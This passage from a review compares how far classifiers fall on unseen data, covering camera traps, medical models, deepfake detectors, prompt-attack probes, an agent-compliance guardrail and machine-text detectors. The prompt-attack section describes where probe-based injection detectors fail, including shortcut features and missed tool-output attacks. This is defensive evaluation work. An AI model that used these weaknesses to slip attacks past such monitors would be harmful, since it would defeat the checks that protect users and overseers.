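On the final test cameras, the gap is 16.0 points by macro F1 but only 4.1 by accuracy. On the validation cameras, it is 9.6 by macro F1 and 13.0 by accuracy. Which group of cameras is harder therefore depends on the metric. This is partly because a smaller share of the validation cameras' photographs were empty, which affects accuracy. Macro F1 also covers only the species present in a given test set, and the two groups of cameras photographed different sets of species.

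### The same benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on the camera-trap data starts from CLIP, a family of networks pretrained on large collections of captioned images. Developers then fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on the benchmark's own data. Fine-tuning tends to damage some of what the network learned in pretraining, and several methods try to limit this.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fine-tuned network's outputs on distorted images close to those of the original network. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's internal representation of an image down into recognisable features, such as "ladder" or "red paint". It then penalises the network for using features that were inactive for that image before fine-tuning. The table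 shows results for both methods, all in the train-to-train setting. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are network designs.

| Year | Source | Network and training | Metric | ID score | OOD score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Koh and colleagues | ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, ERM | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| 2025 | Yuan and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning | F1 | 32.8 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
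| 2025 | Yuan and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, their method | F1 | 51.7 | 39.3 | 12.4 |
| 2025 | Yuan and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, their method | Accuracy | 81.1 | 78.3 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | Yuan and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, their method | Accuracy | 81.1 | 69.4 | 11.7 |
| 2026 | Morelli and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning | Macro F1 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 |
| 2026 | Morelli and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, their method | Macro F1 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 |

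From the first row to the last, the score rose by 7.1 points on new cameras and 2.6 on familiar ones, so the gap shrank by slightly more than a quarter. The switch from ImageNet pretraining in 2021 to caption pretraining may be the reason, but the network design changed too. The newer network achieves most of the improvement over 2021 with ordinary fine-tuning alone. The special method adds 2.5 points on new cameras, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, and does not change the gap.

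Ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP network gives an F1 of 47.2 on familiar cameras in one paper and 32.8 in the other. Morelli and colleagues took their figure from an earlier paper, and Yuan and colleagues describe a split with more cameras than the official one (323 for training and 91 for testing), so the two experiments differ in more than one way. The gaps between familiar and new cameras are still within about a point of each other. More surprisingly, the two networks in Yuan and colleagues' accuracy rows score the same on familiar cameras but nine points apart on new ones.

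CLIP can also label photographs without fine-tuning, by matching them to species names. Morelli and colleagues report that this gives a macro F1 of 8.7 on the familiar cameras and 11.0 on the new ones. Since the network had trained on neither group, comparing the scores roughly indicates which is harder, and there is no sign that the new cameras are. However, the scores are so low that this is weak evidence.

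On the satellite images, the method of Morelli and colleagues reaches an OOD accuracy of 42.8% in the worst region, 10.5 points above the comparable 2021 result from Koh and colleagues. The gaps reported in the two papers, 26.4 points and 16.3 points respectively, are not comparable because they are calculated differently. Morelli and colleagues subtract worst-region accuracy in later years from *average* accuracy in familiar years (69.2%), while Koh and colleagues subtracted one worst-region score from another.

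In pathology, pretraining has helped in some cases but has not removed the problem. Galstyan and colleagues removed most of the error at the fifth hospital by using frozen ImageNet features. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) examines UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow, three much larger networks pretrained on tissue images. Classifiers built on their features still did clearly worse out of distribution at tasks such as telling cancer subtypes apart, and the features still carried information about the institution.

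Some newer field systems score far higher than anything in the table, though on different photographs. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a classifier for African wildlife. A separate network, MegaDetector, first finds the animal and crops the photograph around it, which removes much of the background. Koh and colleagues left this step out of their baseline, partly because MegaDetector's training data are not public. The African classifier had a macro F1 of 99.1 on 6,865 familiar crops and 90.2 on whole photographs from other datasets. The 8.9-point difference does not come only from the change of dataset, because the second test also includes finding the animal. But MegaDetector missed the animal in only 1.6% of the new photographs, while the whole system was wrong on 9.9%, so most of the errors came from naming the species, which the classifier had done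 almost perfectly on familiar crops.

### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers call a test on patients from another institution external validation. Usually they train at one hospital and test at a second, which leaves open whether the second hospital's patients are harder to diagnose. *Deep Learning Model for Osteoporosis Screening From Chest Radiographs*, a 2025 study of two hospitals, Ageo and Misato, avoids this weakness by training a model at each hospital and testing it at the other. The model looks for osteoporosis, a loss of bone density, in ordinary chest X-rays. The published percentages and confidence intervals imply test sets of 504 cases at Ageo, 94 with osteoporosis, and 445 at Misato, 187 with osteoporosis. The table gives the AUC.

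| Training data | Tested at Ageo | Tested at Misato |
|---|---|---|
| Ageo only | 0.898 | 0.734 |
| Misato only | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| Both | 0.928 | 0.804 |

The model trained at Ageo loses 0.164 in AUC when tested at Misato. A model trained at Misato scores only 0.806 there, so 0.092 of the loss reflects harder cases and 0.072 reflects the shift. In the other direction the usual gap is only 0.025, but it understates the effect of the shift because Ageo's cases are easier. The Misato model scores 0.117 lower at Ageo than the local model, so the shift reduced AUC more in this direction despite the smaller gap. These figures are rough, since each AUC has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.05 and the two training sets may differ in size.

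The AUC does not show the worst of the problem because it does not depend on the decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. At Ageo, the Ageo model had a sensitivity of 76.6% and a specificity of 85.9%. At Misato, its sensitivity was 28.3%, so it missed 134 of the 187 cases, while its specificity rose to 96.1%. The Misato model had the opposite problem at Ageo, where it flagged all 94 cases but also 79% of the people without the disease. Each model still ranked patients fairly well at the other hospital, but its threshold was wrong for that hospital.

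Adding 250 images from Misato to the Ageo training data raised sensitivity at Misato from 28.3% to 65.2%, but specificity fell to 77.9%. The AUC rose from 0.734 to 0.775. It reached 0.827 with 1,000 images and did not improve with more.

A 2026 study of skin cancer, *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*, shows the same trade between the two kinds of error. It tests a model on 228 slides from its own institution, 80 from Helsinki and 316 from Radboud in the Netherlands. The researchers did not use the outside slides for training, model selection or setting the threshold. Accuracy was 96.5% internally, 90.0% at Helsinki and 92.4% at Radboud. The share of cancerous slides that the model missed rose from 0.9% internally to 19.3% at Radboud, but specificity also rose, from 93.9% to 99.0%, which kept accuracy high. The missed cancers matter more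 to a surgeon who needs to know whether any tumour is left.

Other medical models have lost almost no performance on external data. In *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, a model that reads fetal heart rate recordings had an AUC of 0.880 internally and 0.862, 0.895 and 0.862 on three external test sets. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reviews models for an eye cancer, including one whose score rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another clinic. The review suggests that the two patient groups may have differed in how many lesions became cancerous, so the higher score is not evidence that the model works better on patients from other clinics.

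*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (October 2026) compares models that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings, and its results depended heavily on which outside dataset the researchers chose. Nine deep networks had internal AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their external results diverged sharply and differed between the two outside datasets. Two older methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, scored 0.670 and 0.690 internally. On one outside dataset they scored 0.305 and 0.324, which means they tended to rate healthy hearts as more likely to have murmurs than hearts that had them, and on the other they detected no murmurs.

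The average gaps in meta-analyses of such studies are small. For predicting a gene mutation in brain tumours from MRI scans, *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* reports a pooled AUC of 0.91 in internal tests and 0.88 in external ones, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.13). *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* pools results for models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Sensitivity was 77% in internal tests and 73% in external ones. Between 2019 and 2026, however, internal AUCs gradually rose while external AUCs gradually fell.

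Pooled figures like these are weak evidence that gaps in medicine are small. Many studies have no external test, so the internal and external averages cover partly different sets of models, and teams whose models fail elsewhere may be less likely to publish. A model can also work at one hospital and miss most patients at another, which an average doesn't show.

### Deepfake detectors on material from the wild

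A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has generated or altered with AI. The fakes that detectors must catch keep changing, because their makers keep switching to new tools. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service whose users, many of them journalists, submitted items they found suspicious. The rest came from posts on X that other users had flagged.

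Seven people labelled the items by tracing sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and dropped any they could not classify. A second check of about a tenth of the labels found less than 10% disagreement. People submit items they find hard to judge, so the test is harder than a random sample from the internet would be, although dropping the unclassified items makes it somewhat easier.

Chandra and colleagues ran three open-source detectors for each medium, then fine-tuned each one on 60% of the new material and tested it on the remaining 40%. The table gives the AUC.

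| Medium | Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
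| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Without fine-tuning, most of the detectors do little better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC falls on average by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, relative to its original value. Guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that falls by 50% from a perfect score does no better than guessing. However, the falls in the table's video rows average 41%, not 50%. The baseline is also not strictly in-distribution, because it uses the test sets from each detector's original paper, which may not match its training data.

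The last column helps to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the task. The audio detectors recover to about 0.9, so most of their loss came from unfamiliar material. However, when the labellers could not tell from sources whether a recording was fake, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which may favour recordings that detectors can recognise. In video, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer way of generating images and video, than on other clips. Fine-tuning reduced that difference to 5.4%.

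Apart from NPR, the image detectors barely improved with fine-tuning, but the images turned out to be less inherently hard than this suggests. A fine-tuned score can show how hard the data are only if the fine-tuning worked, and UFD's did not. The fine-tuned model labelled every image fake and was right 63% of the time. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, used the same approach with better-tuned hyperparameters and reached 81%, close to the 82% of the best commercial image detector.

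The gap has reopened with newer fakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent video generators. They generated the synthetic clips from descriptions or first frames of the real ones, so that both show similar scenes. Nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of face manipulations, averaged an AUC of 0.84 on another older benchmark and 0.56 on the new clips. The best detector on the older benchmark fell from 0.943 to 0.498. Both tests differ from the training data, so these results compare a mild shift with a severe one.

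Some of the loss occurs because the new fakes are more convincing. People recognised 74.5% of the fakes in the older benchmark and 52.6% of those in the new one. The detectors had also been trained to find altered faces, whereas the new clips are entirely synthetic.

One response is to keep replacing the training data. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a commercial system from their company, BitMind, whose training data come from an ongoing contest between people who make fakes and those who detect them. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, its AUC was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, slightly above the best commercial detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested. But the fakes date from 2024 and this version of the system from April 2026, giving it a two-year advantage that no detector has against current fakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of real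 videos, it caught only 24% of fake ones.

### Why the gaps differ so much

The size of the gap depends mostly on the kind of shift. Koh and colleagues also split Amazon and Yelp reviews by date, product category or user, and in many cases found only modest losses. People describe a bad restaurant in much the same words from one year to the next, whereas a new stain or video generator changes details that a network relies on.

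Training on more domains should narrow the gap, but the table of WILDS results is only weak evidence of this because the datasets also differ in task, metric and ID setting. The gap is largest for the dataset with three training hospitals, and the two smallest percentage-point gaps are for the datasets with thousands of repositories or scaffolds, but the camera-trap models lost 16 points despite training on 243 cameras.

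Controlled evidence on whether adding training domains helps is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy first rose and then fell as they added domains under a fixed training budget. Their explanation for the fall concerns methods that force the features of each class to have the same distribution in every training domain. They prove that if a method achieves this exactly, adding domains can never increase the information that its best features carry about the label, and may reduce it. The proof does not apply to ERM, which imposes no such condition. Variety probably helps most when it covers the change the model will encounter, as the 250 images from Misato did.

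The same loss can look large or small depending on the metric. The camera-trap model of Yuan and colleagues loses 2.8 points of accuracy but 12.4 points of F1 on the same photographs, and the osteoporosis model loses 16 points of AUC but 48 points of sensitivity.

These results vary too much to be summarised by a typical figure. Even among those that use the AUC, the gap runs from −0.07 for the eye cancer model to 0.57 for an audio deepfake detector. To know what to expect from a model, a hospital needs results for the same task, at the threshold it will use, from several hospitals that differ from the training sites in the same ways it does.

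## Measured gaps in prompt-attack detectors and other text classifiers

Text classifiers also lose accuracy on new sources, and detectors of malicious prompts are a well-measured example. Most of the detectors Fomin tested are probes, simple classifiers whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. For the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the input is the 4,096 activations of the last layer at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (malicious). The language model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

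Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Developers usually pool such datasets and split the prompts at random, and they often report an AUC above 0.99. Fomin got the same result with five-fold cross-validation, then held out whole datasets instead. Four language models gave these results:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
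|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation suggests that a malicious prompt scores below a harmless one in 0.4% of random pairs. With whole datasets held out, the figure is 8.8%, 22 times as high.

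Both tests cover the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between datasets can't explain the gap. A shortage of training data can't explain it either, because holding out even the largest dataset leaves 86% of the prompts for training, compared with 80% in five-fold cross-validation. Part of the gap may come from pooling the scores of 17 different probes, which can distort an AUC in either direction.

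Six of the datasets have an official test split, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each of them:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
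| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

These gaps are rougher than the AUC gaps because the two accuracy columns use different samples. For Mosscap, the first column covers 27,728 prompts and the second covers 10,114. Deepset's official test split has only 116 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so its true gap could be zero. Fomin used a decision threshold of 0.5 throughout, but the best thresholds for the held-out datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so some of the lost accuracy comes from a badly placed threshold rather than a poor ranking, as with the osteoporosis model.

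### How recognising the dataset gives away the label

Eleven of the 17 datasets in the evaluation contain only one class. Enron contains only harmless business emails. Every Mosscap prompt is malicious and comes with the same instruction to keep a password secret. A probe can therefore label Enron correctly by recognising email formatting, and Mosscap by recognising the password instruction, without learning what makes a prompt malicious.

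In cross-validation, these rules also work on the test prompts. If Mosscap is held out, no training prompt contains the password instruction, so the probe can't learn that rule. It has to rely on whatever Mosscap's prompts have in common with malicious prompts from elsewhere.

The dataset sizes and class shares in Fomin's paper are enough to calculate how well a detector could perform by recognising only each prompt's source. If it identified every source correctly and gave each prompt a score equal to the share of malicious prompts in that source, it would be right about 90% of the time and have an AUC of about 0.97. However, it could not tell a malicious prompt from a harmless one in the same dataset, and it would have no basis for scoring prompts from a dataset it had never seen.

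The activations contain the information such a detector would need. In a text version of "Name That Dataset", Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 sources each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for uniform guessing. Its input came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%. But a probe trained to detect malicious prompts does not necessarily use this information.

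### Evidence that complicates this explanation

The largest accuracy gap in the table is for Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't help in guessing the label. The average gap across the table's four datasets with both classes is 11.8 points. Fomin separately found a gap of 12.5 points across five mixed datasets. Adding a sixth, BIPIA, supposedly raises the gap to 41.1 points, but that would require a loss of about 91 points on BIPIA, and the main probe was still 63.1% accurate with BIPIA held out.

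Single-class datasets therefore can't explain the whole gap. The malicious prompts in a mixed dataset may share a template or vocabulary that its harmless prompts lack, which would give a classifier a shortcut within the dataset. The creators of different datasets may also disagree about what counts as malicious.

Fomin also looked for individual shortcut features. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all datasets, and w_j(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

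r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

A retention near 1 means that the weight hardly depends on any one dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Removing the identified shortcuts from the Llama probe lowered its mean AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features replaced them, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment doesn't rule out dataset identity as a cause either, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and removing 14 probably leaves the source dataset easy to recognise. Low retention is also an imperfect sign of a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain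 kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

Seven standard remedies did little to improve results on held-out datasets. Fomin tested the first in the table on Gemma-3-27B and the others on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | Change on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |
| Train against a classifier that names the dataset | +0.4 |
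| Balance the two classes | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Remove 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The changes appear to be in accuracy, so they cannot be compared directly with the 8.4-point AUC gap. They are small next to most of the accuracy gaps, though. Fomin did not search hyperparameters exhaustively, so better settings may exist. Still, the result fits the DomainBed comparison, where specialised methods rarely beat ordinary training by much.

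In the last and most informative remedy, Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best separate the datasets and removed them before training the probe. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify the dataset evidently also carry information about malice. This overlap is unsurprising because most training datasets have only one class, so knowing the source nearly determines the label. The experiment can't show whether the overlap would persist in a better balanced collection.

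Fomin's choice of layer may make some of the gaps look slightly too small. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin took activations from the layer that gave the best accuracy on held-out datasets, which is a mild form of oracle selection. Results on individual datasets depended heavily on the language model. On InjecAgent, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin warns that holding out datasets understates the loss in real use if the datasets were built with the same methods. Holding out datasets also doesn't measure how well a detector would work against attackers who adapt to it.

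### Other studies of probes

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. The study compares five probe designs, but it is not an independent replication because it shares an author and most of its malicious datasets with Fomin's. The AUC columns cover only the seven datasets that contain both classes, while the accuracy column covers all held-out prompts.

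| Probe | Mean AUC | Standard deviation of AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.164 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.127 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 0.844 | 0.131 | 79.8% |
| Attention-weighted, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.057 | 81.0% |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.879 | 0.084 | 82.1% |

David and colleagues compare the best mean AUC, 0.918, with an in-distribution AUC of 0.998. But the 0.998 comes from the linear probe on the last token, which scored 0.814 on held-out datasets, so its gap is 18 points rather than 8. Even this comparison is inexact, because the in-distribution AUC covers prompts from all 29 datasets, including the 22 where recognising the source is enough to predict the label.

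Accuracy depended more on which dataset was held out than on which probe was used. Across the 29 datasets, its standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the probe. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 between ordinary cross-validation folds, although that figure seems to be 0.01 percentage points of AUC, not a spread in accuracy. Even without a distribution shift, accuracy would vary somewhat more between held-out datasets than between ordinary folds, because each ordinary fold mixes easy and hard prompts from all the datasets. A held-out dataset may contain only harmless prompts, and a probe at a fixed threshold may get almost all of them right or almost all of them wrong.

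In one extreme case, all five probes flagged as malicious at least 97% of the conversations in APIGen-MT, a dataset of harmless conversations in which a language model uses software tools. On xLAM, another harmless tool-use dataset, two probes were right more than 99% of the time, while the small neural network was right 0.2% of the time. Several of the malicious datasets also involve tools, so some probes may have learned to treat the format of tool use as a sign of an attack. David and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, those probes were clearly using dataset identity as a shortcut.

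Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found even larger losses in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes for seven language models, each time using one malicious dataset and one harmless one, so a prompt's source determined its label. In-distribution accuracy was above 98%. On unseen datasets, the probes recognised 79% to 95% of harmless prompts, but at most 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and at most 43% of those in AdvBench. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well in-distribution, with accuracy mostly above 95%. Superficial differences between the datasets were therefore enough for a high score, though this alone does not show that the probes relied on them.

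Wang and colleagues tested that more directly in a second experiment, using a language model to turn malicious requests into harmless ones with the same grammatical form. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When the researchers had these requests paraphrased so that they no longer followed the original form, the probes labelled 83% to 100% as harmless. Sentence form had a large influence on the label, at least in these probes.

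David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved a probe's results on held-out datasets by adding a short instruction after each prompt that asks the language model to classify it. The probe uses the model's activations at the end of the instruction. To get an AUC for datasets without harmless prompts, they compared each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless ones. The average AUC over nine held-out datasets rose by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped almost as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

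The meaningful labels mattered at a strict threshold. When only 1% of harmless prompts may trigger an alarm, the Llama probe caught 31% of malicious prompts without an instruction, 22% with the labels "A" and "B", and 51% with the meaningful labels. The mean AUC without an instruction was 0.90, so a detector with a respectable AUC can still miss 69% of attacks at a usable threshold. David and Fomin did not report matching in-distribution scores, so it is unclear whether the instruction narrows the gap or raises performance everywhere.

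### A classifier that lost only two or three points

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) found a far smaller gap on a different task. Their classifier is a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives a rule, such as a ban on deleting anything without confirmation, and a list of the actions an AI agent took on a website, then decides whether the agent broke the rule. The benchmark has about 60,000 pairs of rules and action lists from five domains: a discussion forum, a map, a code-hosting site, an online shop and the shop's administration pages.

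With one domain held out at a time, accuracy averaged 93.3% on the training domains and 90.8% on the unseen one. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for the shop to 3.4 for the map. Wen and colleagues argue that a classifier that relied on domain-specific templates or superficial traces of how they generated the data would do much worse on an unseen domain. They take the small gap as evidence that the classifier learned patterns of compliance that carry over between websites.

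Their argument applies to cues that differ between domains, but not to cues that all five share. The same agent produced all the action lists, GPT-4o drafted all the rules, and gpt-oss-120B supplied most of the labels. The researchers created extra examples without violations by pairing action lists with randomly chosen rules from the same domain. A classifier could learn that a rule unrelated to the actions usually means "no violation", and this would work equally well on an unseen website. When people relabelled 287 of the pairs, they agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time. The classifier matches those labels slightly more often, so it may have learned some of the labelling model's tendencies.

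There are also good reasons to expect real transfer. Each input contains the rule, so the classifier can compare two texts without having to know what a given site forbids. Every domain has both violations and non-violations, so recognising the website doesn't give away the answer. Two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, reached 89.6% and 90.5% without any training on the benchmark, so it is possible to do the task without learning the quirks of the data. The 4-billion-parameter model scored only 69.0% before fine-tuning, so most of what it gained from training must carry over to unseen domains. That gain could be better rule-checking, familiarity with the shared labelling conventions, or both.

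The small gap is therefore good evidence about performance on new websites whose data is made in the same way, but much weaker evidence about performance on anything else. A better test would use action lists, rules and labels from another team. Prompt-attack datasets come from many teams, which may be one reason their gaps are larger.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Research on detecting machine-written text lets us directly compare performance on a new genre within one benchmark with performance on an entirely new benchmark. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a medium-sized language model, to tell human from machine text. Their main training set, MAGE, covers ten domains, such as news summaries, restaurant reviews and stories, and includes machine text from 27 language models. For the second row of the table, they trained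 on nine domains and tested on the tenth. For the other rows, they used all of MAGE's training data.

| Test data | AUC | Machine texts caught when 1% of human texts trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, familiar domains | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE, unseen domain (average of ten) | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| HC3, answers to questions | 0.988 | 89.6% |
| IntelLabs, peer reviews | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE, mixed texts | 0.787 | 24.2% |
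| FAID, academic texts | 0.718 | 3.8% |

Testing on an unseen domain within MAGE lowered the detector's AUC by about 5 points, while testing on MIRAGE and FAID lowered it by 20 and 26. This is consistent with the idea that domains from one benchmark can resemble each other more than they resemble data from elsewhere. But the detector did slightly better on HC3 than on MAGE, probably because HC3's machine texts all come from an early version of ChatGPT and are easy to recognise. These comparisons do not control for difficulty, so they can't show exactly how much each change of source affects AUC.

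Even the 58.8% in the second row is optimistic, because it uses a threshold that correctly classifies 99% of human texts from the unseen domain as human, and finding that threshold requires human texts from that domain. Without this adjustment, the detector gave 60.4% of human texts from unseen domains a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written, a problem that the AUC of 0.934 does not reflect.

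Shen and colleagues also used FAID to separate the effects of new genres and new language models. They trained a detector on student theses and paper abstracts to distinguish human, machine and jointly written texts. Its accuracy was 93.7% on familiar data, 92.7% on academic texts from unseen language models, 72.7% on English-test essays from familiar models, and 67.7% on essays from unseen models. Extra training on a validation set of the essays raised accuracy on essays from familiar models to 91.5%, so most of the loss came from the change of genre rather than from the essays being harder. The unseen models may have written much like the familiar ones, so these results do not show that a change of language model is always harmless.

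Results also vary between genres when both the genre and the language model are new to the classifier. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested classifiers that use linguistic features, and their average macro F1 ranged from 43.3% on SQuAD (encyclopaedia passages) to 81.1% on SciGen (scientific texts).

Training on more benchmarks does not reliably improve generalisation. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three pooled benchmarks and tested them on a fourth. On MIRAGE, the best pooled detector reached an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.828 for the best detector trained on a single other benchmark. On FAID, the best pooled detector reached 0.828, while a detector trained on MIRAGE alone reached 0.920.

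## When pretraining has already covered the held-out domain

Most of the image classifiers described so far started from a pretrained network, and pretraining can undo the effect of holding out a domain. A developer who holds out the PACS sketches fine-tunes the model only on art, cartoons and photos, but the starting network may already have trained on millions of sketches from the web. The score on the held-out sketches then partly reflects that earlier training, and the gap looks smaller than it would for a style that was new to the network.

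Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used a version of CLIP pretrained on LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images from the web. It labelled 97.0% of the PACS images correctly without any training on PACS. After ordinary fine-tuning on three of the domains, its accuracy on the fourth averaged 85.2%. Because accuracy fell when the model trained on the other domains, the held-out score is a poor measure of how much it learned from them. Teterwak and colleagues also found exact copies of some benchmark images in LAION.

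### What ImageNet pretraining contributes

The problem predates CLIP. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues examined the usual DomainBed practice of starting from a network trained with labels on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images, most of which are photographs. They compared fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which updates only the last layer and so relies almost entirely on features from pretraining. If the score mainly reflected what a model learned from the training domains, fine-tuning should score clearly higher.

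The table shows the results for seven held-out domains. The Fréchet inception distance compares two sets of images by the averages and spread of a network's features, and a smaller distance means the sets are more similar.

| Held-out domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photos | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 | 4.0 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 2.9 |
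| Office-Home, product | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 | 3.8 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 | −0.8 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 | −14.3 |
| PACS, cartoon | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 | −26.6 |
| PACS, sketch | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 | −31.2 |

Linear probing beats fine-tuning on the three domains closest to ImageNet but does much worse on the most distant ones. Yu and colleagues treat this as evidence that information about the test domain leaks in through the pretrained weights. The damage that fine-tuning does to pretrained features could also explain these results, but the pattern does suggest that scores on photo-like domains depend more on pretraining than on the training domains.

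They recommend that researchers either train from scratch or start from self-supervised weights, which come from training on images without labels. They also recommend testing each model on several domains at once, which leaves less to gain from oracle selection. With a self-supervised ResNet-50 called MoCo-v2, fine-tuning again beats linear probing on Office-Home, with 57.3% accuracy against 43.4%. This is weak evidence that the leak is gone, because self-supervised features may need more adjustment before a linear layer can use them. With another self-supervised network, SimCLR-v2, accuracy was only 7.5% with linear probing but 53.8% with fine-tuning.

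Yu and colleagues then ranked ten methods under the old and new protocols. The table shows average accuracy over five datasets, with the rank in brackets, for ERM and five of the other methods.

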